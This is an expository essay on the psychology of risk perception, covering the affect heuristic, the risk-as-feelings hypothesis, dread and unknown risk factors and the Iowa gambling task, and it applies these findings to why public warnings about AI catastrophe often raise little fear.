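# Risk as Feelings: Why Statistical Hazards Raise Little Fear, and What This Means for Warnings about AI Catastrophe

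## Feeling a danger and calculating it

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge dangers and how they feel about them. Much of the research concerns cases in which people's fear doesn't match their judgement, and the standard examples are driving and flying. Most people know that road accidents are common and often deadly, yet they drive to work without thinking about dying. Many of the same people are afraid at take-off, though they know that a crash is very unlikely. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) used this contrast in *Risk as Feelings* to argue that fear and the assessment of risk have partly different causes.

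Survey ratings show the same split. In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) had American adults rate thirty activities and technologies. Participants rated motor vehicles riskier than commercial aviation, at 50 versus 34 on a scale where each participant gave the least risky item a 10. But aviation scored higher on a separate seven-point scale of dread, at 4.5 versus 2.6 for motor vehicles.

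Two theories describe how feelings shape responses to danger. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators proposed the affect heuristic, which holds that people judge a thing's risks and benefits partly by how good or bad it feels. The risk-as-feelings hypothesis of Loewenstein and colleagues adds that emotions at the moment of decision respond to different things than calculation does, and often drive behaviour when the two disagree. Both theories bear on dangers that reach the public as data, models or expert argument. Climate change is the longest-running case. AI catastrophe (mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control, caused by advanced AI) is a newer one, and people who warn of it are asking the public to be alarmed by something nobody has seen.

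### Affect, emotion, worry and perceived risk

A researcher who reports that people "fear" a hazard may have measured any of several things, and they do not always move together.

Affect is the faintest of them. Slovic, Peters and colleagues define it in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (2004) as a feeling of goodness or badness that a person attaches to a thing or an image, with or without being aware of it. To demonstrate it, they ask readers to notice how quickly a feeling comes when they read the word "treasure" and then the word "hate". Researchers usually measure affect with rating scales from good to bad or from nice to awful.

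Emotion here means a stronger feeling, fear or dread, that comes with a change in the body and an urge to act. Researchers can sometimes record it directly. In a card game that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, experimenters measured the skin's electrical response just before players drew from a risky deck. Worry is uneasy thought about a possible harm, and researchers nearly always measure it by asking people how worried they are.

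Perceived risk is a judgement about how dangerous something is, and a person can make it with little emotion. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, 33 participants ranked the thirty items by the risk of dying and then scored each in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky as a 10. Smoking scored 56, level with fire fighting and behind only handguns and nuclear power. Its dread rating was 2.7, slightly below the average for the list. The respondents plainly knew the statistics on smoking but felt no particular dread of it. So a poll in which most people call something "very risky" is weak evidence that they are afraid of it.

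The dread rating rests on a single question about whether people have learned to live with a risk and can think about it calmly, or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction". Because the question is about people in general, someone who enjoys flying could honestly give aviation a six.

Emotions about a risk also differ in when they happen. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 college students to imagine riding in a taxi and finding out that the driver was drunk. They could stay in the cab or get out and walk five miles. The fear a passenger feels as the car drifts across the lane is an *anticipatory* emotion, felt now about something that may happen later. The regret the passenger expects to feel in a hospital bed is an *anticipated* emotion, as is the irritation they expect to feel after walking five miles for nothing. A perfectly calm person can weigh anticipated emotions as further consequences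 of the choice, alongside the injury and the long walk. Decision theorists had already built regret and disappointment into their models in this way, but they had left out the fear people feel while choosing.

The study also shows how hard the fear is to measure. The students rated, from 0 to 5, how worried they would feel if they stayed in the cab. Strictly, they were predicting their worry while in no danger, and the same limitation applies to any questionnaire about how people would feel.

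### The experiential and the analytic mode

Slovic and colleagues place affect within a broader account of two modes of thinking, taken largely from the psychologist Seymour Epstein. In the experiential mode, a person understands the world through images, metaphors and stories that have become linked to feelings. This mode is fast and mostly automatic, and it relies on memories of similar events and how they felt. In the analytic mode, a person reasons with words, numbers and rules of inference, which takes time and conscious effort.

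For warnings, the most important difference between the two modes is what counts as proof. In the experiential mode, which Epstein describes as "experiencing is believing," an image or memory is convincing without further support. An analytic conclusion has to be justified by logic and evidence, and a person can fully accept the justification and still feel nothing.

A small experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein, which Slovic and colleagues retell, shows both modes at work in the same person. Participants could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from either a bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or a bowl with, for example, 7 in 100. Many chose the second bowl. They said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. Slovic and colleagues think the two modes run in parallel, and that analysis works poorly without some guidance from feeling.

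Güss and Powell (2026) still count dual-process theory among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology, but its defenders have made it less rigid. In *Dual Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) addressed five criticisms, including that theorists define the two kinds of thinking vaguely and that the attributes assigned to each kind do not reliably occur together. In Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024), Evans goes further and rejects a single "System 2" in favour of several deliberate systems that all use working memory.

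De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, challenges a more specific assumption, which he calls exclusivity, that only deliberation can produce certain answers. On the classic account of the jelly beans, intuition responds to the number of red ones and only deliberation gets the ratio right. If so, people should do worse when they must answer quickly or hold something else in memory. Early experiments on logical, moral and cooperative choices often found this, but later, larger ones often found little or no effect. De Neys concludes that exclusivity lacks solid support in any of these fields.

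Those fields do not include fear, though. March, Olson and Gaertner (2023), in *Automatic threat processing shows evidence of exclusivity*, reply that De Neys drew on too narrow a range of psychological research, and that automatic reactions to threat do have a capacity of their own.

Other researchers question whether there are two processes. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, instructed 128 people to decide intuitively or deliberately, and found that one model could account for both kinds of decision. De Neys had argued in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021) that there was not yet good evidence to settle whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or in degree. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior* (Sherman and Klein, 2023)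 states what is probably the safest position for the study of risk. Research on fear needs only the claim that feelings about a hazard and judgements about it depend on partly different features, whether or not they come from two systems. Researchers can test that claim by measuring both.

### Dread risk and unknown risk

In the 1970s, researchers began to study which features matter. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. The scales measured how voluntary the risk is, how immediate the harm is, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how far a careful person can avoid it, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers,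 how much people dread it, and how likely it is to be fatal when something goes wrong.

Many of these ratings rise and fall together across the list. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of related ratings, produced two factors that captured about 80% of the variation. Later work produced the versions of these factors that researchers still use. *Dread risk* covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal and that provoke gut-level dread. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that seem new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood.

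Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with the same thirty items and 75 usable participants recruited online. The ranking of the items by perceived risk had barely changed in 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83), and two factors again explained most of the variation, this time 84%. Dread explained a larger share than before. In 1978 the unknown factor had explained nearly three times as much variation as dread, but in 2013 the split was 47% to 37%.

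Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, ran a larger version with 382 participants and 24 items, including contemporary concerns such as global warming and fake news. They found the two factors again in the averaged ratings, but only modest support for them in individual people's ratings. The two dimensions are therefore a good description of how a group distinguishes between hazards, but a much rougher guide to how any one person responds to them.

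In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, hazards that scored higher on the dread factor were perceived as riskier, but those that scored higher on the unknown factor were perceived as *less* risky, by about the same amount. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the common view that people fear a risk more when it is hard to understand or when science has too few answers about it. Both claims can be true, because perceived risk is not fear. A plainer explanation is that the poorly understood items on the list were mostly things like food colouring and contraceptives, which hardly anyone expects to be fatal. The data therefore provide very little evidence about hazards that are both poorly understood and deadly.

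The correlations between dread and each of the other eight ratings are more useful for the present question. The table gives Fox-Glassman and Weber's figures across the thirty items, with the signs arranged so that a positive number means more of the feature goes with more dread.

| Feature of the hazard | Correlation with dread |
| --- | --- |
| Fatal when something goes wrong | 0.75 |
| Beyond the exposed person's control | 0.70 |
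| Kills many people at once | 0.68 |
| Involuntary | 0.39 |
| New | 0.19 |
| Poorly understood by those exposed | −0.19 |
| Poorly understood by science | −0.27 |
| Delayed | −0.28 |

Only the top three are statistically reliable with so short a list.

### What "statistical hazard" runs together

A statistical hazard is a danger that people know mainly through data, models or expert argument, rather than through events they have lived through or can easily picture. The term covers low probability, delay, and the lack of any mental image or experience of the danger, which do not always occur together.

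People can fear an event even when it is unlikely, as some airline passengers fear a crash. They can also know a common hazard, such as heart disease, mainly as a number. According to Nieman Reports, people fear heart disease less than plane crashes, although it causes hundreds of thousands more deaths.

Delay may explain the low dread of smoking, whose harm the 2013 participants placed far in the future (5.5 on the seven-point scale). They placed the harm from X-rays even later and gave X-rays a dread rating of 2.5. Yet they also put the harm from nuclear power on the delayed side of the scale, at 4.4, and gave nuclear power the highest dread rating, 5.3. If delay reduces fear, something else about nuclear power more than offsets that effect.

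That leaves images and experience, which are separate things. Hardly any of the people who dread a reactor accident have been through one, but most can picture one. A death from food colouring is much harder to picture. The nine scales don't help here, because none of them measured how easily a person could imagine the harm or whether the person had ever experienced it. None measured probability either. Loewenstein and colleagues list both how vividly a person can imagine the consequences and what the person has been exposed to in the past among the things that affect feelings but barely affect assessments.

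This makes the weak response to some warnings harder to explain than it looks. Suppose fear works as an alarm that marks a danger as needing attention and action. A global catastrophe would be fatal, beyond anyone's personal control and deadly to many people at once, and these are the features at the top of the table. A forecast of one should therefore frighten people at least as readily as a nuclear power station does, but it often does not when it is presented as a curve on a chart or a percentage in an expert survey. Since the forecast already describes the harm, the weak response must come from the probability, the distance in time, or the lack of anything to picture or remember.

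## How liking or disliking shapes the risk people see

The affect heuristic is one reason a danger that people can't picture might leave them unmoved. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) describe how people often judge how risky something is by consulting a feeling about it, which comes from images, rather than by going through its features.

When someone hears the words "nuclear power", images come to mind, which can be ideas, words and sounds as well as pictures. A lifetime of learning has marked each image as good or bad, some strongly and some hardly at all. Slovic and colleagues call the collection of marks an "affect pool". If a pollster asks how risky nuclear power is, the person gets a general impression from the pool, say a bad one, and answers "very risky". If the pollster then asks how beneficial it is, the person uses the same impression and answers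 "not very". This takes much less effort than weighing pros and cons or remembering many examples.

Researchers use word association to study the images. They give people a word or short phrase, ask several times for the first thought that comes to mind, and then have them rate each thought from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). One respondent's thoughts about San Diego included good beaches, the zoo and a busy freeway, and the ratings summed to 10. The same person's thoughts about Denver summed to 1, because a busy airport and busy streets each scored −2. In one study, scores like these predicted where people went on vacation over the following 18 months.

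### Why risk and benefit look like opposites

The theory grew partly out of a finding in the 1978 survey of thirty hazards that the more beneficial people thought an activity was, the less risky they thought it. In that survey and later ones, people tended to see smoking, alcoholic drinks and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse. This surprised Slovic and colleagues, who expected riskier activities to bring greater benefits in reality, if the two were related at all. A very useful activity may be safe or dangerous, but one that is both useless and dangerous is unlikely to last, since society would ban it.

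In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit followed people's feelings about the activity. People who liked an activity, such as using pesticides, tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. The affect heuristic predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that people were using it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues acknowledged in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that participants may have calmly worked out whether each activity was worthwhile on balance, then given that overall judgment when asked about either risk or benefit.

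Another problem is that the claim about the world depends heavily on which items are on the list. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) used 64 everyday activities. On a seven-point scale, the Swedish students in the study rated taking cocaine 6.2 for risk and 1.6 for benefit, and drinking water 1.7 for risk and 6.0 for benefit. Explaining those answers doesn't require a theory of feelings, because the inverse relationship is correct for a list with many items like these.

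Skagerlund and colleagues also ran an online survey and analysed responses from 575 Swedish adults. One group rated only the risks of the 64 activities, another rated only the benefits, and a third rated both. In the group that rated both, the activities' average risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.85. The correlation was −0.86 when the two sets of averages came from different people. A very strong correlation between averages can therefore appear without any one person linking the two judgements, although the researchers take the result as a sign that the heuristic is robust. Within individuals who rated both, the mean correlation was −0.50, which is substantial but much weaker.

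### Changing one judgement by informing people about the other

Experiments can partly address this. If people judge both risk and benefit from one feeling, then information about benefits alone should change that feeling and, through it, the judged risk. Information about risks alone should likewise change the judged benefit. Finucane and colleagues derived four predictions from this idea.

| What people read | Predicted change in feeling | Predicted change in the other judgement |
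| --- | --- | --- |
| The benefit is high | More favourable | Judged risk falls |
| The benefit is low | Less favourable | Judged risk rises |
| The risk is high | Less favourable | Judged benefit falls |
| The risk is low | More favourable | Judged benefit rises |

Someone who judged risk and benefit separately would not show any of these changes, because the texts about risk contained no information about benefit, and vice versa.

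To test the predictions, the researchers had just over two hundred students at the University of Oregon rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read one of the four kinds of short text about each technology, the same kind for all three, and rated everything again. The low-risk text on nuclear power covered the industry's safety record and its on-site federal inspectors. Among students who read it, the average risk rating for nuclear power fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits.

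The averages moved as predicted in 10 of the 12 combinations of text and technology, but individual results were less consistent. Only half of the 657 attempts to change a rating changed the targeted rating as intended. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. The tendency is real, since predicted moves were about twice as common as opposite ones. But fewer than a quarter of all attempts produced the full pattern in one person, so most students did not show the pattern in the diagram for any given technology.

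In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three technologies and texts. They registered their plans in advance and analysed responses from 1,552 people, half American and half British. The main correlations between changes in risk ratings and changes in benefit ratings were −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British sample, slightly stronger than the original −0.75.

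These correlations compare average changes across 12 combinations of text and technology, so they don't show that the two judgements are almost perfectly linked in people's minds. For each combination, the researchers divided the average change in the rating that the text was about by its standard error, to measure how clearly the average moved. They did the same for the other rating, then correlated the two lists of 12 numbers. The result doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, and it is only a weak guide to how far anyone moved. Half of the texts pushed a rating up and half pushed one down, so the 12 points fall into two clusters, and in a large sample a small but consistent effect is enough to bring the correlation close to −1.

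On average, participants who read that the risk was high lowered their rating of the benefit by 1.01 points on the ten-point scale, and those who read that the risk was low raised it by 0.74. Participants who read that the benefit was high lowered their rating of the risk by 0.62. These effects are modest, but the researchers used a better statistical method than the original study and a sample about seven times as large.

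The remaining prediction failed. People who read that a technology had little benefit thought it less beneficial, but their judgement of its risk hardly changed (−0.14, slightly in the wrong direction). This fits the original experiment, where the two exceptions were the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and on food preservatives. Efendić and colleagues offer two explanations. Bad news about benefits may stir less feeling than news about risk. Or people may know that useless things are seldom very dangerous, in which case they are doing the reasoning that the heuristic is supposed to replace. The nuclear text might also have led readers to the sensible conclusion that a small industry poses a small risk, because it described nuclear power as a small share of the electricity supply that other sources could replace.

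### Judging quickly, and judging as an expert

Finucane and colleagues also tested the theory by hurrying people. If feeling is a quick way to reach a judgement, people with less time should rely on it more, which should strengthen the link between high perceived risk and low perceived benefit. Fifty-four first-year psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit.

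Time pressure made the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit much stronger in one analysis of the data, but only somewhat stronger in another. The first analysis took each item separately and tested whether the students who thought it riskier also thought it less beneficial. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. The second analysis looked within individual students, across 21 of the items. There the average correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that the researchers describe as approaching significance. Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the inverse relationship "increased greatly" under time pressure, which is true only of the first analysis.

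The two groups didn't differ much in speed either. Their total times work out at roughly four and a half seconds per rating with the clock and five and a half without it. One extra second is unlikely to switch people from feeling to analysis. De Neys found that early time-pressure results for logical and moral choices often shrank or disappeared in larger experiments, and the replication by Efendić and colleagues didn't include this time-pressure experiment.

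Skagerlund and colleagues studied the same question by comparing 41 students on a short test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Students who did better on the test showed a weaker inverse relationship between the risk and benefit they perceived, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence (a correlation of 0.32). That fits the theory, though with so few students the result only just reached statistical significance.

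Liking and disliking also shape the risk that experts see. The best-known evidence is a survey of the British Toxicological Society described by Slovic and colleagues. The toxicologists quickly and intuitively rated 30 chemical items from bad to good, including benzene, aspirin, second-hand cigarette smoke and dioxin in food. They then judged the risk from a very small exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. The worse a toxicologist felt about a chemical, the riskier he or she tended to judge the tiny exposure. This held for 95 of the 97 respondents, with a median correlation of −0.50. Slovic and colleagues reason that the toxicologists should have judged all of these risks to be low and about equal, however they had rated the chemicals.

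This evidence is better in one respect than the correlations from the information experiments, because the researchers computed it for each person separately. It is still a correlation, though, and the toxicologists' knowledge could have influenced both their judgements of risk and their likes and dislikes. A specialist who believes that a carcinogen has no completely safe dose has an analytic reason to rate benzene as riskier than aspirin at any exposure, and would also rate benzene as bad for that reason. The survey does rule out the idea that training makes judgements of risk independent of likes and dislikes.

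### Whether feeling does the work

None of the information experiments shows that a feeling links the two judgements. Finucane and colleagues called their texts manipulations of affect, but they never measured how the students felt about nuclear power before and after reading. Efendić and colleagues didn't measure feelings either, and they say a more cognitive explanation remains possible. One they raise is that people may just take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

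The researchers asked the American participants how pleasant they were feeling in general. The inverse relationship was somewhat stronger among people in a more pleasant mood, but an earlier study had found that it was stronger when people felt bad.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, a study of attitudes to climate change, notes that much of the research assumes that affect drives perceived risk rather than the reverse. But people may come to dislike a chemical because they learn that it is dangerous, and the toxicologists' ratings would look the same in either case.

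The main rival explanation is the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in the 1970s. Under this heuristic, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone might estimate the risk of a heart attack by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) tested the two heuristics against each other in *How Do People Judge Risks*. In their first study, 33 students in Basel saw every pair from a list of 24 cancers and judged which cancer in each pair kills more people in Switzerland. The students also reported how many people they knew who had died of each cancer, and rated each one on the features that make up dread risk.

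The researchers then checked which measure better predicted each student's choices, using only the pairs on which both made a prediction. Counting the deaths among people the student knew predicted 74% of choices correctly, while dread predicted 54%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second study, with 85 students and 41 causes of death from floods to diabetes, the gap was much smaller, with 81.5% for counting known deaths and 76.7% for dread.

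When another group in that study judged which cause of death carried the higher *risk*, dread and recall predicted their answers about equally well. The same was true when participants decided how much public money to spend on saving one person. So which theory fits better depends partly on the question. Feeling seems to matter little when people estimate a death toll, and more when they judge a risk or put a value on preventing it.

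Recall is also limited because most people know few victims of any hazard. In the cancer study, it could distinguish between the risks in only a quarter of the pairs, while dread could do so in nearly two thirds. About a third of the participants in the second study fitted a model in which people consult their memories first and rely on dread when memory isn't enough to decide. Recall can't help people judge a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody knows any victims of it.

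In *How do People Judge Risk?*, Efendić (2021) tried to change what people remembered and felt, because measuring these alone can't show whether they affect judgments of risk. He asked 143 Americans to write down either two or eight people they knew of who had died from each of 11 causes, and showed some of the causes with an unpleasant picture, such as a car crash. People asked for eight gave higher estimates of the annual death toll (a median of 30,000, against 25,000 for those asked for two) and wanted to spend more money on preventing a death. The pictures made no difference to the estimates or to the amount people wanted to spend.

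This result is only weak evidence against affect, because the pictures barely changed how people felt about each risk. They shifted the average by about one point on a 100-point scale. When asked to recall deaths, participants couldn't think of anybody more than 60% of the time, and being asked for eight may have suggested to them that such deaths are common.

In an older experiment, people who had to list twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who listed six, apparently because twelve were so hard to find. If ease of recall determined how people judged risk, asking for eight deaths should have lowered their estimates too. It raised them, so the number of cases seems to have mattered more than how easily people recalled them. Efendić also found some sign that the two theories belong together, in that remembering more deaths made people feel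 worse and feeling worse raised their estimates, though the statistical support for this chain was very thin.

### Whether "good" and "bad" are feelings at all

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg raised the more basic objection that ratings from good to bad measure an attitude, not an emotion. Someone can think nuclear power is bad as calmly as they think a tax is bad. If the scales measure attitudes, the finding that people who dislike nuclear power also call it risky is close to a truism, because thinking something is dangerous is an ordinary way of being against it.

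Some of the researchers' own vocabulary supports him. *Risk Perception and Protective Behaviors During the Rise of the COVID-19 Outbreak*, a study from Italy, describes the affect heuristic as resting on an "affective attitude". Its example is that people's beliefs about whether nuclear power is good or bad best predict the risks and benefits they see in it. Finucane and colleagues define affect as both a state a person is in and a quality a person associates with a thing.

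The evidence on actual emotions is mixed. Pachur and colleagues had participants rate how strongly each cause of death evoked anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and contempt. These ratings predicted judgements of risk so badly that the researchers left the results out of the paper. Yet a single question about how much dread each cause evoked predicted judgements well, and dread was closely related to fear and sadness. It is plausible that emotion in general doesn't drive judgements of risk but that dread may.

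Sjöberg's point is worth accepting when designing warnings. The affect heuristic can explain why people who dislike a technology call it risky, but they may still not dread it, as with smoking.

### Hazards with few images, and hazards people like

If the theory is even roughly right, a person who has few images of a hazard has little to base a judgment on, however important the hazard is. Slovic and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Christopher Hsee in which people pretended to be music students buying a used dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay far more for the bigger one. But when separate groups each saw only one, people would pay more for the small intact dictionary, because hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot, while everyone knows that a torn cover is bad.

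Hsee concludes that a fact influences a judgement in proportion to how easily and precisely people can turn it into a good or bad impression. An expert forecast of a harm that has never occurred may be like the number of entries. It could be the most important fact about a technology, but most people would have no feeling for it.

People asked how risky a technology is probably answer from their opinion of the technology as a whole. Financial analysts seem to do something similar. Yoav Ganzach found that their judgements of unfamiliar stocks fitted a model in which they start from an overall attitude, so they expect a stock they think is good to have both a high return and a low risk. The affect heuristic therefore predicts that people will judge a product they use every day and find helpful to be low in risk, even when its benefits are unrelated to the harm it could do. Familiarity may lower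 the judged risk further. A review of more than 200 experiments found that repeated exposure alone makes people like something more, although the typical experiment used nonsense phrases, faces or Chinese characters rather than technologies.

The replication by Efendić and colleagues supports this prediction, since praise for a technology's benefits lowered its judged risk. But it also suggests that criticizing the benefits doesn't raise judged risk, so persuading people that a chatbot is less useful than they thought probably won't make them see AI as more dangerous. Information about the danger itself is more likely to do that, and in the replication it also made people think less of the benefits. This makes it harder to convince people of the common argument that the same abilities will make advanced AI both extremely useful and extremely dangerous. Someone who judges usefulness and danger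 from a single feeling will find it easier to accept one half of that argument than the whole.

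## When fear and assessment disagree, which one drives behaviour

A passenger can sincerely believe that flying is safe and still be afraid. The affect heuristic can't account for this, because people who use it judge a technology's risks from their feeling about it, so their feeling and judgement agree. Loewenstein and colleagues proposed the risk-as-feelings hypothesis to explain such cases.

### How the model works

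They were arguing against expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In that theory, a person gives each possible outcome of an option a value, called its utility (u), and a probability (p), then multiplies and adds:

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The person picks the option with the highest total. A passenger in the drunk driver's taxi would do this sum for staying in the cab and for walking five miles. The passenger might be frightened, but the fear would not affect the choice.

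Loewenstein and colleagues keep the calculation and add feelings as another influence on behaviour. Their model has four steps:

1. The person considers the possible outcomes, including any regret or relief they expect to feel, and how likely each one is.
2. These outcomes and probabilities produce both a cognitive evaluation ("this is dangerous") and feelings such as fear. The feelings also depend on how vividly the person can picture a crash, how soon it could happen and what mood they are already in, which have little or no effect on the evaluation.
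3. The evaluation and the feelings influence each other.
4. Both influence what the person does.

The last step refers to behaviour rather than decisions because some responses to danger hardly count as decisions. A driver who skids on ice and slams on the brakes hasn't weighed any options.

In expected-utility theory, two people who agree on all utilities and probabilities must value the options the same way. Under the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, they may still choose differently because one of them pictures a possible crash more vividly. A person may also change their mind as the danger gets closer, without learning anything new.

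The risk-as-feelings hypothesis differs from the affect heuristic partly in emphasis. Slovic and his collaborators treat a feeling mainly as information that helps people reach a judgement. Loewenstein and colleagues agree that feelings and judgements usually work together, but add that emotions often make people do things they themselves think are a mistake.

Most psychologists would agree that feelings and evaluations influence each other. Judging something dangerous can make a person afraid of it. In the other direction, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who had just read sad newspaper articles estimated higher risks of death from floods, disease and other causes than people who had read happy ones. Because each can strengthen the other, a mild worry can build into panic.

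Loewenstein and colleagues call two other claims in the model controversial. The first is that feelings can arise without any cognitive evaluation, and the second is that an evaluation affects behaviour partly by producing a feeling. If the second is right, someone who judges a risk to be serious may do little about it unless the judgement also worries them.

### Fear without an evaluation

A sudden loud noise frightens people before they know what caused it. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux found direct connections in the brain that could explain this. They run from the sensory thalamus, which first processes signals crudely, to the amygdala, which plays a central part in fear, without passing through the cortex. Other researchers injected people with procaine, which activated the amygdala and produced panic with no obvious cause. People also reported strong foreboding when researchers electrically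 stimulated fear-related parts of the brain, described in one case as "Somebody is now chasing me."

Phobias are the clearest everyday case of fear overriding judgement. The anxiety researcher David Barlow describes people with anxiety disorders as typically "well aware that there is little or nothing to fear" in the situations they find so difficult. They still avoid them. But this evidence comes from a selected group, since people whose judgement overrides their fear, such as the many nervous passengers who fly anyway, have little reason to see a clinician.

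The direct pathway probably matters little for statistical hazards, because it requires something to see or hear. A forecast provides only words and numbers, which people have to understand before they can be frightened by them. Fear of a statistical hazard therefore has to come from thinking about it, so the link from evaluation through feeling to behaviour matters more here.

### Studies of worry and losing one's nerve

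Some of the evidence for that link comes from comparing the choices people make for themselves with those they make or predict for others. Loewenstein and colleagues describe work by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman, who found that more anxious people preferred safer options for themselves but not for a hypothetical other person. If anxious people were cautious only because they thought bad outcomes were more likely, they should have been cautious for the other person too.

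The drunk-driver study used a similar comparison. Students rated how worried they would be and how likely they would be to get out of the cab, then predicted both ratings for the average student at their university. On scales from 0 to 5, they expected to be more worried than the average student (3.71 against 3.16) and more likely to get out (2.93 against 2.39). Students who saw a bigger gap in worry between themselves and the average student also tended to see a bigger gap in the likelihood of getting out (correlation 0.58).

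That is a fairly strong correlation, but it doesn't show that worry would make anyone leave. A student who thought drunk drivers were more dangerous than most students realise would report both more worry and more willingness to walk. Also, all the answers came from one questionnaire.

Ned Welch, who co-wrote "Risk as Feelings", offered students a dollar to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 declined. When the time came, he let everyone reconsider. Six of the nine withdrew, and none of the 49 changed their minds. This fits the idea that fear rises as a risky moment approaches, but the students who had declined presumably hadn't prepared a joke, so they had little reason to join in. Loewenstein and colleagues also accept that practical considerations carry more weight as an event gets closer.

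Another version of the experiment deals with these problems better. Before making their first choice, 32 students watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining*, and another 30 did not. Students who had seen the clip rated their fear of telling a joke at 7.3 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.1 for the others, and 6% of them agreed to tell one, compared with 33% of the others. By the following week, none of the students who had seen the clip were willing, compared with 13% of the others, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

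A horror film contains no information about the risks of telling a joke in class, so watching one shouldn't change a calculation based on those risks. The film may still have made students more pessimistic about how the joke would go, because feelings influence evaluations. Loewenstein and colleagues report the students' fear and their choices, but not how they expected the class to react. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that fear from an unrelated source can change what people do, at least when only a dollar and some embarrassment are at stake.

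### Whether people without fear choose badly

If people need feelings to act on their judgements, we would expect those who lack the feelings to know what is good for them but fail to do it. Surgeons who performed frontal lobotomies in the 1940s described patients a little like this. The patients could still imagine things and often had lively emotions, but imagining something no longer seemed to make them feel emotion about it. They were impulsive and took risks.

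The neurologist Antonio Damasio developed this idea into the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). According to the hypothesis, after an option has turned out badly a few times, thinking about it again brings back some of the bodily reaction to those bad results. That reaction steers the person away from the option, sometimes before they can explain what is wrong with it.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others tested the hypothesis with the Iowa gambling task, the card game in which experimenters recorded players' skin responses. Players draw 100 cards from four decks, without knowing in advance how the decks differ or when the game will end. Every card from two of the decks wins $100 in play money, but some also carry losses so large that players lose an average of $25 per card. Every card from the other two decks wins only $50, but the losses are small enough that players gain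 an average of $25 per card.

Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks. They also began to show a stronger skin response just before drawing from a $100 deck, apparently before they could say that those decks were bad. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, did not develop this response. They kept drawing from the $100 decks, even though some could say which decks were bad.

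This looks like a laboratory version of knowing about a danger and doing nothing about it. But the best-known criticism of the experiment concerns what healthy players know. Bechara's team had asked them open questions, such as what they knew about the game, and people often leave things out when answering such questions. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and again after every ten. The students rated each deck, estimated its average payoff and said which they would choose if they had to stick with one.

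When students chose well, they could nearly always identify a good deck and give estimates that justified the choice. Throughout the game, more of them tended to know which decks were best than drew from those decks. Their choices can therefore be explained without an unconscious bodily signal. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the study repeated only part of their experiment, with no patients and no skin measurements. The objection is fair, because without skin measurements nobody can tell whether the students' knowledge came before or after the bodily response.

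Maia and McClelland used other researchers' work to question the rest of the evidence. In the original game, the bad decks also had the biggest swings between wins and losses. When Tomb and colleagues gave the good decks the biggest swings, players' skin responses were stronger before they drew from those decks. This suggests the response has more to do with uncertainty than danger.

Trouble unlearning a good first impression, rather than a lack of fear, may also explain the patients' behaviour. One of the $100 decks begins with nine wins before a loss of $1,250, so it looks good at first. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with damage to the same brain area did about as well as healthy players. Maia and McClelland concluded that the hypothesis had lost almost all of its support, though nobody had disproved it.

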